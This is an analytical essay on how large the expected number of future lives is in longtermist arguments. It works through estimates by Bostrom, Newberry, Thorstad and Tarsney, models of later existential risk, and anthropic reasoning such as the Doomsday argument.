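Ord's limits also depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. If the expansion stopped accelerating, travellers could reach an unlimited number of galaxies. Ord doubts that this would give them infinite resources, because most matter may have decayed before they arrived and because they would sooner or later meet other civilisations. If the acceleration instead grew strong enough, it would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

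Estimates based on starlight may greatly understate the energy available. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7%. Waiting could increase the amount of computing even more, because Landauer's minimum energy for computation falls with the temperature. In about 500 billion years the background temperature of space will be a trillionth of what it is now, so the same energy could in principle do a trillion times as much computing. Ord treats this as an upper bound, since it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably in such cold. He also notes that Bennett, Hanson and Riedel have questioned the value of waiting.

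All these totals assume that no other civilisation has claimed the space. In a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's figures, one commenter cites the economist Robin Hanson's theory of "grabby aliens", which holds that fast-expanding civilisations may be common and that humanity would soon run into their borders. Another replies that one can divide the figures by a thousand. That is a fair reply about the size of the numbers, but aliens would also change how much depends on human survival. If they would settle the same galaxies after humanity died out, and their lives are worth as much as human lives, then most of the lives in those galaxies would happen anyway and should not be counted in N.

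### Bostrom's estimates

The largest numbers in this debate come from Nick Bostrom, who has published several. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the loss from a delay in settling space, so his figures are for a single century. He counted 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around the Milky Way. With ten billion people around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people at once. For digital minds, he assumed that a computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations per second and that a brain performs about 10^17. That gives 10^25 minds per star and 10^38 in all. If each star is as bright as the Sun, each mind gets 40 watts, which is close to Newberry's assumption.

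Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) estimates how many lives the reachable universe could hold over its whole future. Probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 2 × 10^20 stars. If a tenth of those stars have a habitable planet, and a billion people live on each planet for a billion years, the total is 10^35 biological lives. If people lived in rotating space habitats instead of on planets, the total would rise to about 10^43.

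To estimate the number of possible digital lives, Bostrom assumes that solar collectors surround every star and power computers working close to Landauer's limit. Each star then supports about 10^47 operations per second for 10^18 seconds, or some 30 billion years. The reading guide *Superintelligence 8* gives a total of at least 10^85 operations, enough for 10^58 emulated lives.

| Estimate | Stars | People or minds per star | Centuries | Lives |
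|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom 2003, biological | 10^13 | 10^10 | 1 | 10^23 |
| Bostrom 2003, digital | 10^13 | 10^25 | 1 | 10^38 |
| Bostrom 2014, biological | 2 × 10^20 | 10^8 on average | 10^7 | 10^35 |
| Bostrom 2014, digital | 2 × 10^20 | 10^29 | 3 × 10^8 | 10^58 |
| Newberry 2021, digital | 8 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^10 | 10^54 |

Bostrom's two 2014 totals, one for biological people and one for digital minds, differ by a factor of 10^23, mostly because he assumes that the digital minds have far more energy and time. His biological people live on the surface of one planet in every tenth star system and use a tiny part of the starlight, while his computers use all of it and run about 30 times as long. Each settler in Newberry's Solar System has 20 megawatts, whereas one of Bostrom's digital minds needs about 4 milliwatts. At those rates, the same amount of energy would support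 about five billion times as many digital minds as settlers.

The same difference explains why Newberry's total for biological lives in the reachable universe is at least ten billion times Bostrom's. Newberry points out that a billion people per star system is below almost every estimate of what the Earth alone could support.

Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, came between these two works. It gives a figure of 10^16 lives if a billion people live on Earth for a billion years. For the accessible universe, it gives 10^34 years of biological life (10^32 lives of a century each) and 10^54 years of digital life (10^52 lives).

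### Why the largest scenario sets the average

Bostrom estimates how many people could live. N is an expected number, so it also depends on how likely each scenario is, and Newberry lets readers choose their own probabilities. The table uses Newberry's published totals for biological lives. Its example is someone who is 90% sure that humanity, if it survives, will never leave the Earth, and who divides the remaining 10% among the other scenarios.

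| Scenario | Credence | Lives if it happens | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 90% | 10^14 | 9 × 10^13 |
| Solar System | 9% | 10^27 | 9 × 10^25 |
| Milky Way | 0.9% | 10^36 | 9 × 10^33 |
| Reachable universe | 0.1% | 10^45 | 10^42 |

The average is 10^42, and all but about one part in a hundred million of it comes from the last row. This person is 90% confident that about 10^14 people will live, yet uses an N 10^28 times larger. Halving the Earth's population or doubling how long it lasts would not visibly change the average. The credence in intergalactic settlement would have to fall to about one in a hundred billion before the Milky Way contributed as much to the average.

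If digital minds are possible, the average rises again. Giving 10^54 digital lives a one-in-a-billion chance adds 10^45 lives to the average, a thousand times the total in the table.

Newberry's headline estimate of 10^30 expected lives is hard to reconcile with his view that it would be unduly sceptical to think intergalactic travel close to impossible. For the average to be that low, he could assign a probability of at most 10^-15 to 10^45 biological lives, and at most 10^-24 to 10^54 digital lives.

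His worked example for a sceptic has a similar problem. The sceptic gives the Solar System a 1 in 10,000 chance, rules out anything larger, and expects only a trillionth of humanity's resources to go to digital minds. Multiplying 10^-4 by 10^27 gives 10^23 lives. The digital share adds about 0.1%, because Newberry assumes that digital lives are a billion times as efficient, and a billion times a trillionth is a thousandth. He reports 10^28 lives, which is 100,000 times as many as his printed inputs produce. The gap may come from his Monte Carlo model, which draws each input at random from a range and averages the results. If the ranges are wide and lopsided, the average can far exceed the product of the central values.

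Bostrom's 2013 paper contains a larger slip, in a passage that advocates of the argument often repeat. He gives his 10^52 digital lives only a 1% chance of being right. Cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, he then says, is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. His inputs give

**10^52 × 0.01 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives**

A hundred billion times a billion is 10^20, so he understated his own result ten-billion-fold.

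An error of ten orders of magnitude in the number of future lives would not change the conclusion, because 10^20 lives and 10^30 lives both far outweigh anything a donor could achieve for people alive today.

The largest scenario also affects what is worth working on, because it accounts for nearly all of the average number of lives. In the table, raising the chance of intergalactic settlement from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles that average, as would raising humanity's chance of survival from 50% to 100%. Anyone who takes the average at face value should therefore care as much about what people do after surviving as about whether they survive.

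### Whether digital minds would have welfare

A computer that imitates a person adds nothing to N if it feels nothing and nothing can go well or badly for it. Newberry's main evidence for digital persons is a set of surveys in which AI researchers predicted when machines would be able to do all human work. He accepts that such machines need not be persons in the moral sense, and treats digital persons as somewhat less likely for that reason. But a machine could do every job without having any experiences, so these predictions are weak evidence about whether machines will have welfare.

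Researchers disagree about whether a computer could be conscious. Computational functionalists hold that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whether in neurons or silicon. If they are right, a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued against functionalism in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He thinks consciousness depends on being a living organism and that conscious AI is unlikely on the current path, though more plausible if engineers make systems more like brains or living things.

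No experiment can yet settle the dispute, but Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed a partial method in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025). They take theories of consciousness from neuroscience, work out which features to look for in a machine under each theory, and check whether a given system has them. The result can raise or lower our confidence that the system is conscious. It cannot show that the theories are right, and several of the most useful ones assume functionalism.

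This uncertainty reduces the expected number of lives surprisingly little. Someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that digital minds have welfare should still expect 10^52 lives rather than 10^54. The chance would have to be one in a billion to bring the digital total down to the 10^45 biological lives in the same scenario, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that confident when experts are divided.

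It is less clear what to count. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader objects that Bostrom's figures take small, short-lived individuals as the unit of value. Bostrom's later work with Carl Shulman describes digital minds that could be practically immortal, easy to copy and capable of much stronger pleasure than people are. Nobody has a good way to say how many human lives one such mind is worth, or whether a thousand identical copies count a thousand times as much as one.

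The sign of w, the average value of a life, is also uncertain. Bostrom assumes that the emulated people live rich and happy lives. If their owners instead ran them as cheap labour and most of them suffered, w would be negative, and a larger N would make the future worse.

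## How later risks and limits to growth shrink the expected number of lives

Surviving AI does not protect humanity from later dangers, which could still cause its extinction. Yet many published estimates of N assume that people survive for an entire span, such as a million or a billion years.

### If the risk never falls

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, works out the effect of later dangers with a model he takes from Toby Ord. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that each century carries the same probability r of extinction. Humanity has a 1 − r chance of surviving this century, a (1 − r)² chance of surviving this one and the next, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

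**v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r**

If existential risk is 20% in every century, slightly above Ord's estimate for the next hundred years, the whole future has an expected value equal to only four centuries like this one, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1% per century.

Now suppose that an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and does nothing about later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. So

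**gain = f × r × v/r = f × v**

The risk r cancels out because, when it is higher, the action removes more danger but the future it protects is worth less. If r is 20% and f is 10%, the action cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18%. This adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v, a gain of 0.1v, or a tenth of the value of one century. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only v.

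This runs against the common view that a higher risk makes it more important to act. Thorstad adds that pessimism weakens the case for acting even more if the cut in risk is measured in percentage points. Removing one point gains 0.5v when the risk is 2% per century but only 0.05v when it is 20%. The model gives this result because it uses the same r for this century and all later ones. Only the later risk makes the future smaller, and someone can think the present is very dangerous without thinking the same of the year 3000.

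The results can be converted into numbers of lives by assuming ten billion people per century, as Greaves and MacAskill do in their restricted estimate. The table uses their figure that $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the risk by one in 100,000, and varies only the risk after this century.

| Later risk per century | Expected centuries if humanity survives this one | Expected lives | AI safety compared with bednets |
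|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 50 billion | 2 times as cost-effective |
| 1% | 100 | 1 trillion | 40 times |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 trillion | 400 times |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 100 trillion | 4,000 times |

Greaves and MacAskill's hundred trillion lives thus corresponds to a later risk of 0.01% per century, over a thousand times lower than Ord's estimate for this century. A constant risk of 20% per century removes nearly all of AI safety's advantage over bednets but leaves it slightly ahead. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable at today's low level of spending, but he disputes the claim that its value is astronomical.

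### If the danger passes

The gain is far larger if the risk soon falls. If the risk is 20% this century but 0.01% in every later century, surviving this century is worth 10,000v, and an extra 2% chance of surviving it is worth 200v. That is 2,000 times what the same action gains if the risk stays at 20%.

The time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of Carl Sagan's, is that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. The astronomical figures depend on this hypothesis, at least for anyone who thinks the current risk is high, and on how long the dangerous period lasts. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a 20% risk per century until the danger ends. The one-century column follows from Thorstad's formula, and the other columns are his own figures.

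| Risk per century afterwards | 1 century of danger | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

The gain shrinks to the right because humanity probably dies out before it reaches safety. It has an 11% chance of surviving ten such centuries and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty. *High risk, low reward* compares humanity to a person with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, who should try hard to survive until Monday. If the same danger lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

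Growth can partly substitute for a fall in risk, but not by much if the risk stays high. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth gains 0.5v. If it grows with the square of that number, the gain is 4.5v, and if it grows with the cube, 60.5v. One would expect cubic growth if people spread through space in every direction at a constant speed. At a risk of 0.2% per century, cubic growth makes the gain about 75 million v, so fast growth matters most to people who already think humanity is fairly safe.

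Lowering the risk in all future centuries would not help much either. On Thorstad's figures, if the risk is a constant 20% per century, cutting it permanently by a tenth is worth 0.56v and by nine tenths is worth 45v, where v is the value of one century.

### Three mistakes in published estimates

*Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2024) applies this reasoning to other people's published estimates. The worked examples below come from an earlier version, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023).

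He first objects to using cumulative risk, the chance of catastrophe over the whole future, instead of period risk, the chance in a single century. Nick Bostrom concluded from his figure of 10^16 lives (a billion people on Earth for a billion years) that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. That is correct if the cut adds a one in 100 million chance of surviving the entire billion years. But humanity can have even that chance only if the risk in each century is below about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than many longtermists think it is now.

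People alive today can mostly affect the risk in their own century and perhaps a few more. If Bostrom's cut in risk applies only to this century, and every later century carries a 20% risk, the cut is worth about 50 lives instead of 100 million. Lowering the cumulative risk would require cooperation between generations that cannot reward or punish each other. In Thorstad's example, the aim is an average risk of one in a million per century. If the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it.

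His next objection is that estimates for one danger leave out the others, which he calls background risk. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie calculated the cost of saving a year of life by spending $250 billion on biosecurity. They assumed this would remove 1% of the risk of a biological catastrophe, and that without such a catastrophe ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. But people who escape an engineered pandemic may still die in a nuclear war or an AI takeover. The table shows the cost per year of life for three estimates of the biological risk, before and after Thorstad's corrections.

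| Assumptions | Biological risk of 0.5–2% per century | 0.005–0.014% | 0.00016–0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $0.13–0.50 | $18–50 | $31–1,600 |
| With a total risk of 20% per century | $50–200 | $7,100–20,000 | $12,500–625,000 |
| And with the 1% cut limited to this century | $250–1,000 | $35,000–100,000 | $60,000–3.1 million |

His table has $5.00 as the top of the first range, but the formula gives $0.50. The background risk raises the cost 400-fold, and limiting the cut in risk to this century raises it another fivefold. Together they raise the cost of biosecurity 2,000-fold, because the expected future shrinks from 10,000 centuries to five.

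Thorstad uses $100 per year of life as a benchmark for the best global health charities. At a total risk of 20% per century, biosecurity can meet this benchmark only near the top of the highest estimated range for biological risk. If it reduces risk only in this century, it misses the benchmark across that whole range. At a total risk of 1% per century, biosecurity costs at most $50 per year of life under the same range, so it meets the benchmark even if it reduces risk only in this century.

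The remaining mistake is to assume that people will fill all the space available to them. If fertility stays low, only 20–30 billion more people will be born, even without a catastrophe. MacAskill's figure of 50 quadrillion is about two million times larger. This correction applies to digital minds only if they also stop growing in number before they fill the available space, and Thorstad notes that people could program them to value expansion.

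He also recalculates the estimates for space. A constant risk of 20% per century reduces the Milky Way's expected number of lives from 10^36 to 4 × 10^25, which is still enormous, but this generously assumes that the galaxy is full from the start. At a tenth of the speed of light, settlers would need about a million years to cross it, and humanity has practically no chance of lasting that long at that level of risk. The expected number of lives depends on whether the population grows faster than its chance of survival falls.

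### Growth through space and the chance of losing everything

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney compares two ways for a philanthropist to spend $1 million. Spending it on public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health. Spending it on reducing existential risk would raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by p.

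Tarsney chooses a very low p. He supposes that if everyone worked only on humanity's survival for a thousand years, they could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the total working hours in that time, so p is 2 × 10^-14. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI safety implies about 10^-8 per million dollars, which is half a million times higher.

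In his main model, people begin to settle other stars a thousand years from now and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star adds 300 million good years of life per year, and the Earth adds six billion. Meanwhile there is a constant yearly chance r of an event that cancels the effect of the original spending. This could be a catastrophe that destroys the civilisation humanity had managed to keep. It could also be the rise of a new civilisation, on Earth or elsewhere, that would have taken humanity's place had it died out. In either case it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. The value of the spending is

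**p × ∫ (value on Earth + value per star × stars reached by time t) × e^(−rt) dt**

The number of stars reached grows roughly with the cube of time, because the settled region is a sphere whose radius grows steadily. The chance that no cancelling event has happened by time t is e^(−rt), where r is the rate of such events. However small r is, this chance eventually falls faster than the number of stars grows, so the expected total is finite. But if r is small, the settlers will probably reach a great many stars before a cancelling event happens.

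With these numbers, reducing existential risk beats public health if r is below about 0.000135 per year, or 1.3% per century. Tarsney considers this rate high but plausible for the long run. The threshold applies only after the first thousand years, so it is compatible with very high risk today.

The result is extremely sensitive to r. Multiplying a cubic function of time by an exponential decline and summing over time gives a total proportional to 1/r⁴, so dividing r by ten multiplies the value by about 10,000. If r is 1 in 10,000 per year, the spending is worth 3.3 times as much as public health spending. If r is 1 in 100,000, it is worth 33,000 times as much, and nearly all of this value arises within the first one to two million years, so the trillions of years in the largest estimates of N add almost nothing.

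Slower expansion makes the threshold harder to meet. Thorstad objects that settlers would not leave a new planet until it became crowded. If they stay a thousand years on each planet and stars are five light years apart, they spread at one two-hundredth of the speed of light. The threshold then falls to 0.0000145 per year, or about 0.15% per century. With this slower expansion, public health would be 500 times better at Tarsney's original threshold.

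If people never leave the Earth, reducing existential risk is the better option only when the later risk, r, is below about 1 in 80 million per year. This threshold is so low largely because p, the assumed reduction in risk from the spending, is tiny. With Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 10^-8, and assuming that their reduction in risk lasts through the first thousand years, the threshold rises to 0.6% per year, or about 45% per century. So a sceptic who rejects the spending because of later risk must also be pessimistic about how much the money achieves, or else be very pessimistic about later centuries.

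### Whether some chance of lasting safety is enough

Nobody can be sure that later risk will stay high. A natural reply to Thorstad is therefore that even a modest credence in lasting safety restores most of what his corrections remove. One can test this with the numbers above. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the risk falling from 20% to 0.01% after this century, and a 90% chance to it staying at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth

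**0.1 × 200v + 0.9 × 0.1v ≈ 20v**

This is a tenth of the value under certain safety, so the reply is wrong if "most" means more than half. But it is 200 times the value under constant risk. Even a 1% chance of safety gives 2.1v, which is 21 times the value under constant risk. The safe future adds more to the expected value than the dangerous one unless the chance of safety is about 1 in 2,000 or lower.

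*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, makes the general point with two estimates of yearly extinction risk. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1%, and Yew-Kwang Ng thought this at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible should average the expected futures these imply, 1,000 and 10,000 years. The average, 5,500 years, corresponds to a constant yearly risk of about 0.018%, which is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. The reply also quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or a very low probability of surviving a billion years.

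Averaging refutes the claim that high risk today makes the future's expected value small, but it does not show that 10% is the right credence in lasting safety. Safety also has to come soon for the expected value to be large, since a 10% chance of reaching it after ten dangerous centuries is worth only 2.8v.

It also affects what one should work on. For the person who gives lasting safety a 10% chance, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about 10v, while raising the chance of lasting safety by one point is worth about 80v. If there is a known way to make lasting safety more likely, working on that could therefore be eight times as valuable as reducing this century's risk by the same amount.

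### Reasons to expect lasting safety

Ord, in *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, argues that the dangerous period is unlikely to last more than a few centuries, because humanity will either reduce the risk to a sustainable level or destroy itself. This is a good argument that the period will be short, since nobody survives a high risk for long, but it gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other. If there are still people in 50,000 years, the risk must have fallen, but the chance of anyone surviving that long could still be tiny.

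Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity will grow wiser as it grows more powerful. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad finds this too vague to support a fall in risk of several orders of magnitude. He uses international unity as an example. Some countries already hold at least 5% of the world's people, so a world government would answer to at most twenty times as many people as their governments do, and would have perhaps twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. That is a real improvement, but the figures above depend on the risk falling a thousandfold or more.

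Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that people should spend a growing share of their income on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose. In his economic model, consumption raises existential risk and safety work lowers it. Under a range of conditions, a society that allocates its resources optimally drives the risk towards zero.

Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he doubts that it applies to the dangers people fear most. Misaligned AI and engineered pathogens come from new technology more than from consumption. Safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it. Countries also do not allocate resources optimally, because each would like the others to pay for safety that benefits them all.

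Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 per century. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably defeat a small colony on Mars easily. Colonies around distant stars would be safer, because a disaster could take years to reach them even at the speed of light, but such colonies probably won't exist for millennia.

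Tarsney also points out that almost nobody a century ago could have imagined the risks that most worry people now. Technology created those risks and may create more. The rise in risk over the past hundred years gives some reason to expect a further rise.

### Whether aligned AI would make humanity safe

Even if AI were made safe, other risks would still limit the expected number of future lives. Suppose AI is dangerous only during the transition to systems more capable than people, and the other risks in Ord's estimate stay the same in later centuries. Those risks total about 7% per century, so humanity can expect to last about 14 more centuries. Cutting a 10% risk from AI by a tenth is then worth just over 0.1v, hardly more than in the model where nothing improves.

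The value can be much larger only if aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues what people want, also removes the other dangers. Many people who work on AI risk expect it to. A system far more capable than people might detect a new pathogen within hours, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a hostile rival. Bostrom has suggested that it could put civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage every existential risk. Thorstad leaves this argument aside because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper, so his case against the time of perils doesn't address the most relevant reason for believing in it here.

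*Charting the precipice*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examines that reason more closely. It lists 18 premises that the argument may need, covering the current danger, the power of aligned AI to end it, the value of the future and the moral framework. The paper does not assign its own probabilities to them, but it gives an illustration. If the premises were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all 18 were true would be 0.00038%. At 75% each, it would be 0.56%.

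These figures probably make lasting safety look much less likely than it is. The premises are correlated, as Rethink Priorities says, since an AI system capable of stopping pandemics would probably also be good at stopping hostile AI. Several premises concern other matters, such as whether animals will have bad lives or whether future people count as much as present ones. Five of them bear directly on whether aligned AI would make humanity safe:

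- It is capable enough to deal with every other existential risk.
- It can stop misaligned AI systems that people build later.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- Bad actors never gain control of it.
- No unforeseen danger destroys humanity first.

If each of the five has a 50% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is about 3%. At 75% each, it is 24%. In the earlier example, where safety after this century makes the action worth 200v, the action's expected value would be about 6v at 50% and about 47v at 75%. One scholar quoted by Rethink Priorities thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching such a secure state, which would make the expected value at least 100v.

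All these estimates are guesses, and permanence is the hardest part to judge. At a risk of 0.01% per century, a fatal failure would happen on average only once in about a million years. Preventing every engineered pandemic for that long might require the AI to monitor laboratories everywhere, and Rethink Priorities asks how much freedom people would have to give up in exchange. A system with that much control could also make a tyranny permanent.

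## What our early place in human history implies

If 10^24 people are still to come, everyone born so far is in roughly the first ten-trillionth of humanity. Some physicists and philosophers find such an early position hard to believe and take it as evidence that the total is much smaller, which would lower N. A related argument accepts that the future may be vast, but holds that people alive now are therefore very unlikely to be among the few who can decide how it goes, which would lower Δp.

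### The Doomsday argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter proposed the Doomsday argument in 1983, and the philosopher John Leslie later developed it. It relies on the self-sampling assumption, which is that you should reason as though you were randomly selected from everyone who ever lives.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott adapts an example of Leslie's in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007). One urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10 and another holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000. You pick an urn at random, draw a ball, and get number 7. The chance of drawing that ball was 1 in 10 from the first urn and 1 in 1,000 from the second, so the odds are 100 to 1 that you picked the first.

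In the Doomsday argument, people take the place of the balls. Someone born today is about the 117-billionth person. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever be born, and that you start with only a 5% credence in the smaller total. A random person has a 1 in 200 billion chance of holding your place in the order if the total is small, and a 1 in 200 trillion chance if it is large. Your place is therefore 1,000 times as probable on the smaller total, and Bayes' theorem says to multiply the odds by that ratio:

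**(5 ÷ 95) × 1,000 ≈ 53 to 1**

Your credence in the smaller total rises from 5% to 98%. The expected number of future births falls from 190 trillion to 3.8 trillion.

The smaller total could come about without a catastrophe. It leaves room for 83 billion more births, about as many as there would be if fertility settled at 2.0 children per woman and humanity slowly dwindled. This matters for the formula because low fertility reduces N if humanity avoids an early catastrophe, whereas an early catastrophe is already part of p, which cancels out.

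With more than two hypotheses, the update divides the probability of each total by its size. Large futures then no longer dominate the average, which becomes

**new average total = 1 ÷ (old average of 1/total)**

Suppose someone assigns a 90% probability to a future of 10^14 lives on Earth and 0.1% to one of 10^45 lives across the reachable universe. The expected number of future lives is then 10^42, but it falls to about 1.1 × 10^14 after updating on our early place in human history. The argument would remove nearly all the expected lives that space settlement adds, leaving about as many as in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate.

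### Gott's interval

Gott reached a similar conclusion without choosing hypotheses in advance. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and assumed that he had come at a random moment in its life. On that assumption, there was a 50% chance that the wall was in the middle half of its life, in which case it would stand for between a third of its current age and three times that age. Gott (1997) recalls in *A grim reckoning* that he told a friend it would probably stand for another two and two-thirds to 24 years, and it fell 20 years later.

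The rule gives a 95% chance that the present falls in the middle 95% of the lifetime. At least a fortieth has then passed and at least a fortieth remains, so the future is between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. With 117 billion past births, that means between 3 billion and about 4.6 trillion future births. At today's rate, the lower figure would take 22 years to reach and the upper one 34,000 years. Scientific American gives the corresponding 50% range as 156 to 468 billion total births, including past ones.

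Even the top of the 95% range is less than a twentieth of the restricted estimate of a hundred trillion lives. That many lives would make AI safety about 180 times as cost-effective as bednets. At the bottom of the range, counting people now alive as well, AI safety would be less than half as cost-effective as bednets.

In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993), Gott himself counted years, and put humanity's total lifespan at between 0.2 and 8 million years, based on the 200,000 years it has already existed. The upper limit allows a future more than 200 times longer than 4.6 trillion births would take at today's rate. The rule gives different limits depending on whether you think of yourself as living at a random moment or as being a random person, and it doesn't determine which is right.

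The rule has a good record on predictions that people can check. Gott applied it to the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day his 1993 paper came out. By his 2007 count, it had been right about 295 and wrong about 17, with one undecided. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2000) accepts that the rule has some truth but denies that it works universally. He proposed testing it on his colleagues' dogs. Gott expected the rule to do well on all 24 dogs together, but said that nobody should apply it to the youngest or oldest alone.

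Anyone who knows how long dogs live can predict a puppy's future better than Gott's rule can. Gott agrees that such data are better where they exist, and uses his rule for humanity because nobody has records of how long other intelligent species last. But people do know something about humanity's situation, including its current dangers and birth rates. A good average record across politicians does not show that the rule should override such knowledge.

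### The self-indication assumption

The main reply to the Doomsday argument adds a second principle, the self-indication assumption. Under this assumption, your existence is evidence for a large population, because a world with more people has more chances to include you. Before considering your birth rank, you therefore multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the number of people it predicts. In the example, this exactly cancels the Doomsday update.

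| Stage of reasoning | 200 billion births in all | 200 trillion births in all |
|---|---|---|
| Starting credence | 5% | 95% |
| After self-indication | 0.005% | 99.995% |
| After also learning your birth rank | 5% | 95% |
| Birth rank without self-indication | 98% | 2% |

*Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen 2019) discusses a case by Nick Bostrom that shows a drawback of the self-indication assumption. Physicists have narrowed the possible theories of the universe down to two, and the physical evidence favours neither. One implies a trillion trillion observers, the other a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between the theories. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because self-indication already makes the second theory a trillion times more likely. Almost everyone thinks the philosopher is being presumptuous.

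Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks she has overlooked her knowledge that she is at one particular place and time, which holds exactly one person on either theory. A random observer is a trillion times less likely to be there if the second theory is true, and this cancels the boost to that theory. He adds that learning her birth rank would not then revive the Doomsday argument. If her location is occupied even in a short human history, she already knows that she was born before all the extra people in a long one. Defenders of the original case can answer that a universe with a trillion times as many observers probably also has many more in exactly her situation, so the boost would remain.

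Bostrom rejects self-indication and instead objects that the Doomsday argument's result depends on the reference class, the group from which you are supposedly a random draw. There is often no principled way to choose this class, and the choice is especially awkward for digital minds. Gott asks people who expect AI to give humanity a billion-year future, "Why am I not an intelligent machine?" The question has force only if machines belong in the same class as the people asking it. Mogensen is not persuaded by Bostrom's objection, since every inference from frequencies requires some choice of class.

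### Whether the argument limits the average

Newberry, who relies partly on self-indication, has two further replies. One is that, given unlimited time, the Doomsday argument itself implies an infinite expected number of people. A puzzle from the statistician Harold Jeffreys helps to show why. A traveller arrives in an unfamiliar town and sees a tram numbered 100. If he starts by giving equal weight to every order of magnitude for the number of trams, the chance that the town has at least n trams is 100/n, or 50% for 200 trams and 10% for 1,000.

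By the same reasoning, the chance that at least n people will ever live is 117 billion divided by n. A total ten times as large is a tenth as likely to be reached, so each tenfold range of totals adds the same amount to the average. With no upper limit, there are infinitely many such ranges, so the average is infinite.

Newberry's mathematics is correct, but the infinite average doesn't help anyone who thinks that physics sets some limit on population, however high. Each tenfold range of possible population totals adds about 270 billion people to the average. If the total cannot exceed 10^58, Bostrom's highest estimate for the reachable universe, there are 47 such ranges and the average is about 13 trillion. That is an eighth of the restricted estimate for life on Earth alone.

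His other reply is that the argument only sets a prior, which evidence about humanity's prospects can replace. This works fairly well against Gott's version, which uses only past duration, but not against Carter and Leslie's. Their starting credences of 5% and 95% already reflect that evidence, and birth rank then shifts the odds a thousandfold. Resisting that shift requires rejecting self-sampling, accepting self-indication or disputing the reference class.

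### The improbability of living at the decisive time

Parfit believed that we live "during the hinge of history", the few centuries that will decide whether humanity has a long future. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that this is unlikely. He measures a period's influence by how much expected good a given amount of resources can do if spent then rather than invested. He tests the claim that people today are among the very most influential ever, out of an astronomical number of people.

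If a trillion trillion people are still to come, a random person has a one in a million trillion chance of being among the million most influential. With only a hundred trillion people, the chance is one in 100 million. Raising one in 100 million to one in ten would require evidence that is about ten million times more likely if the person is among that million than if they are not. This ratio is called a Bayes factor. A medical trial that just meets the usual standard of significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive.

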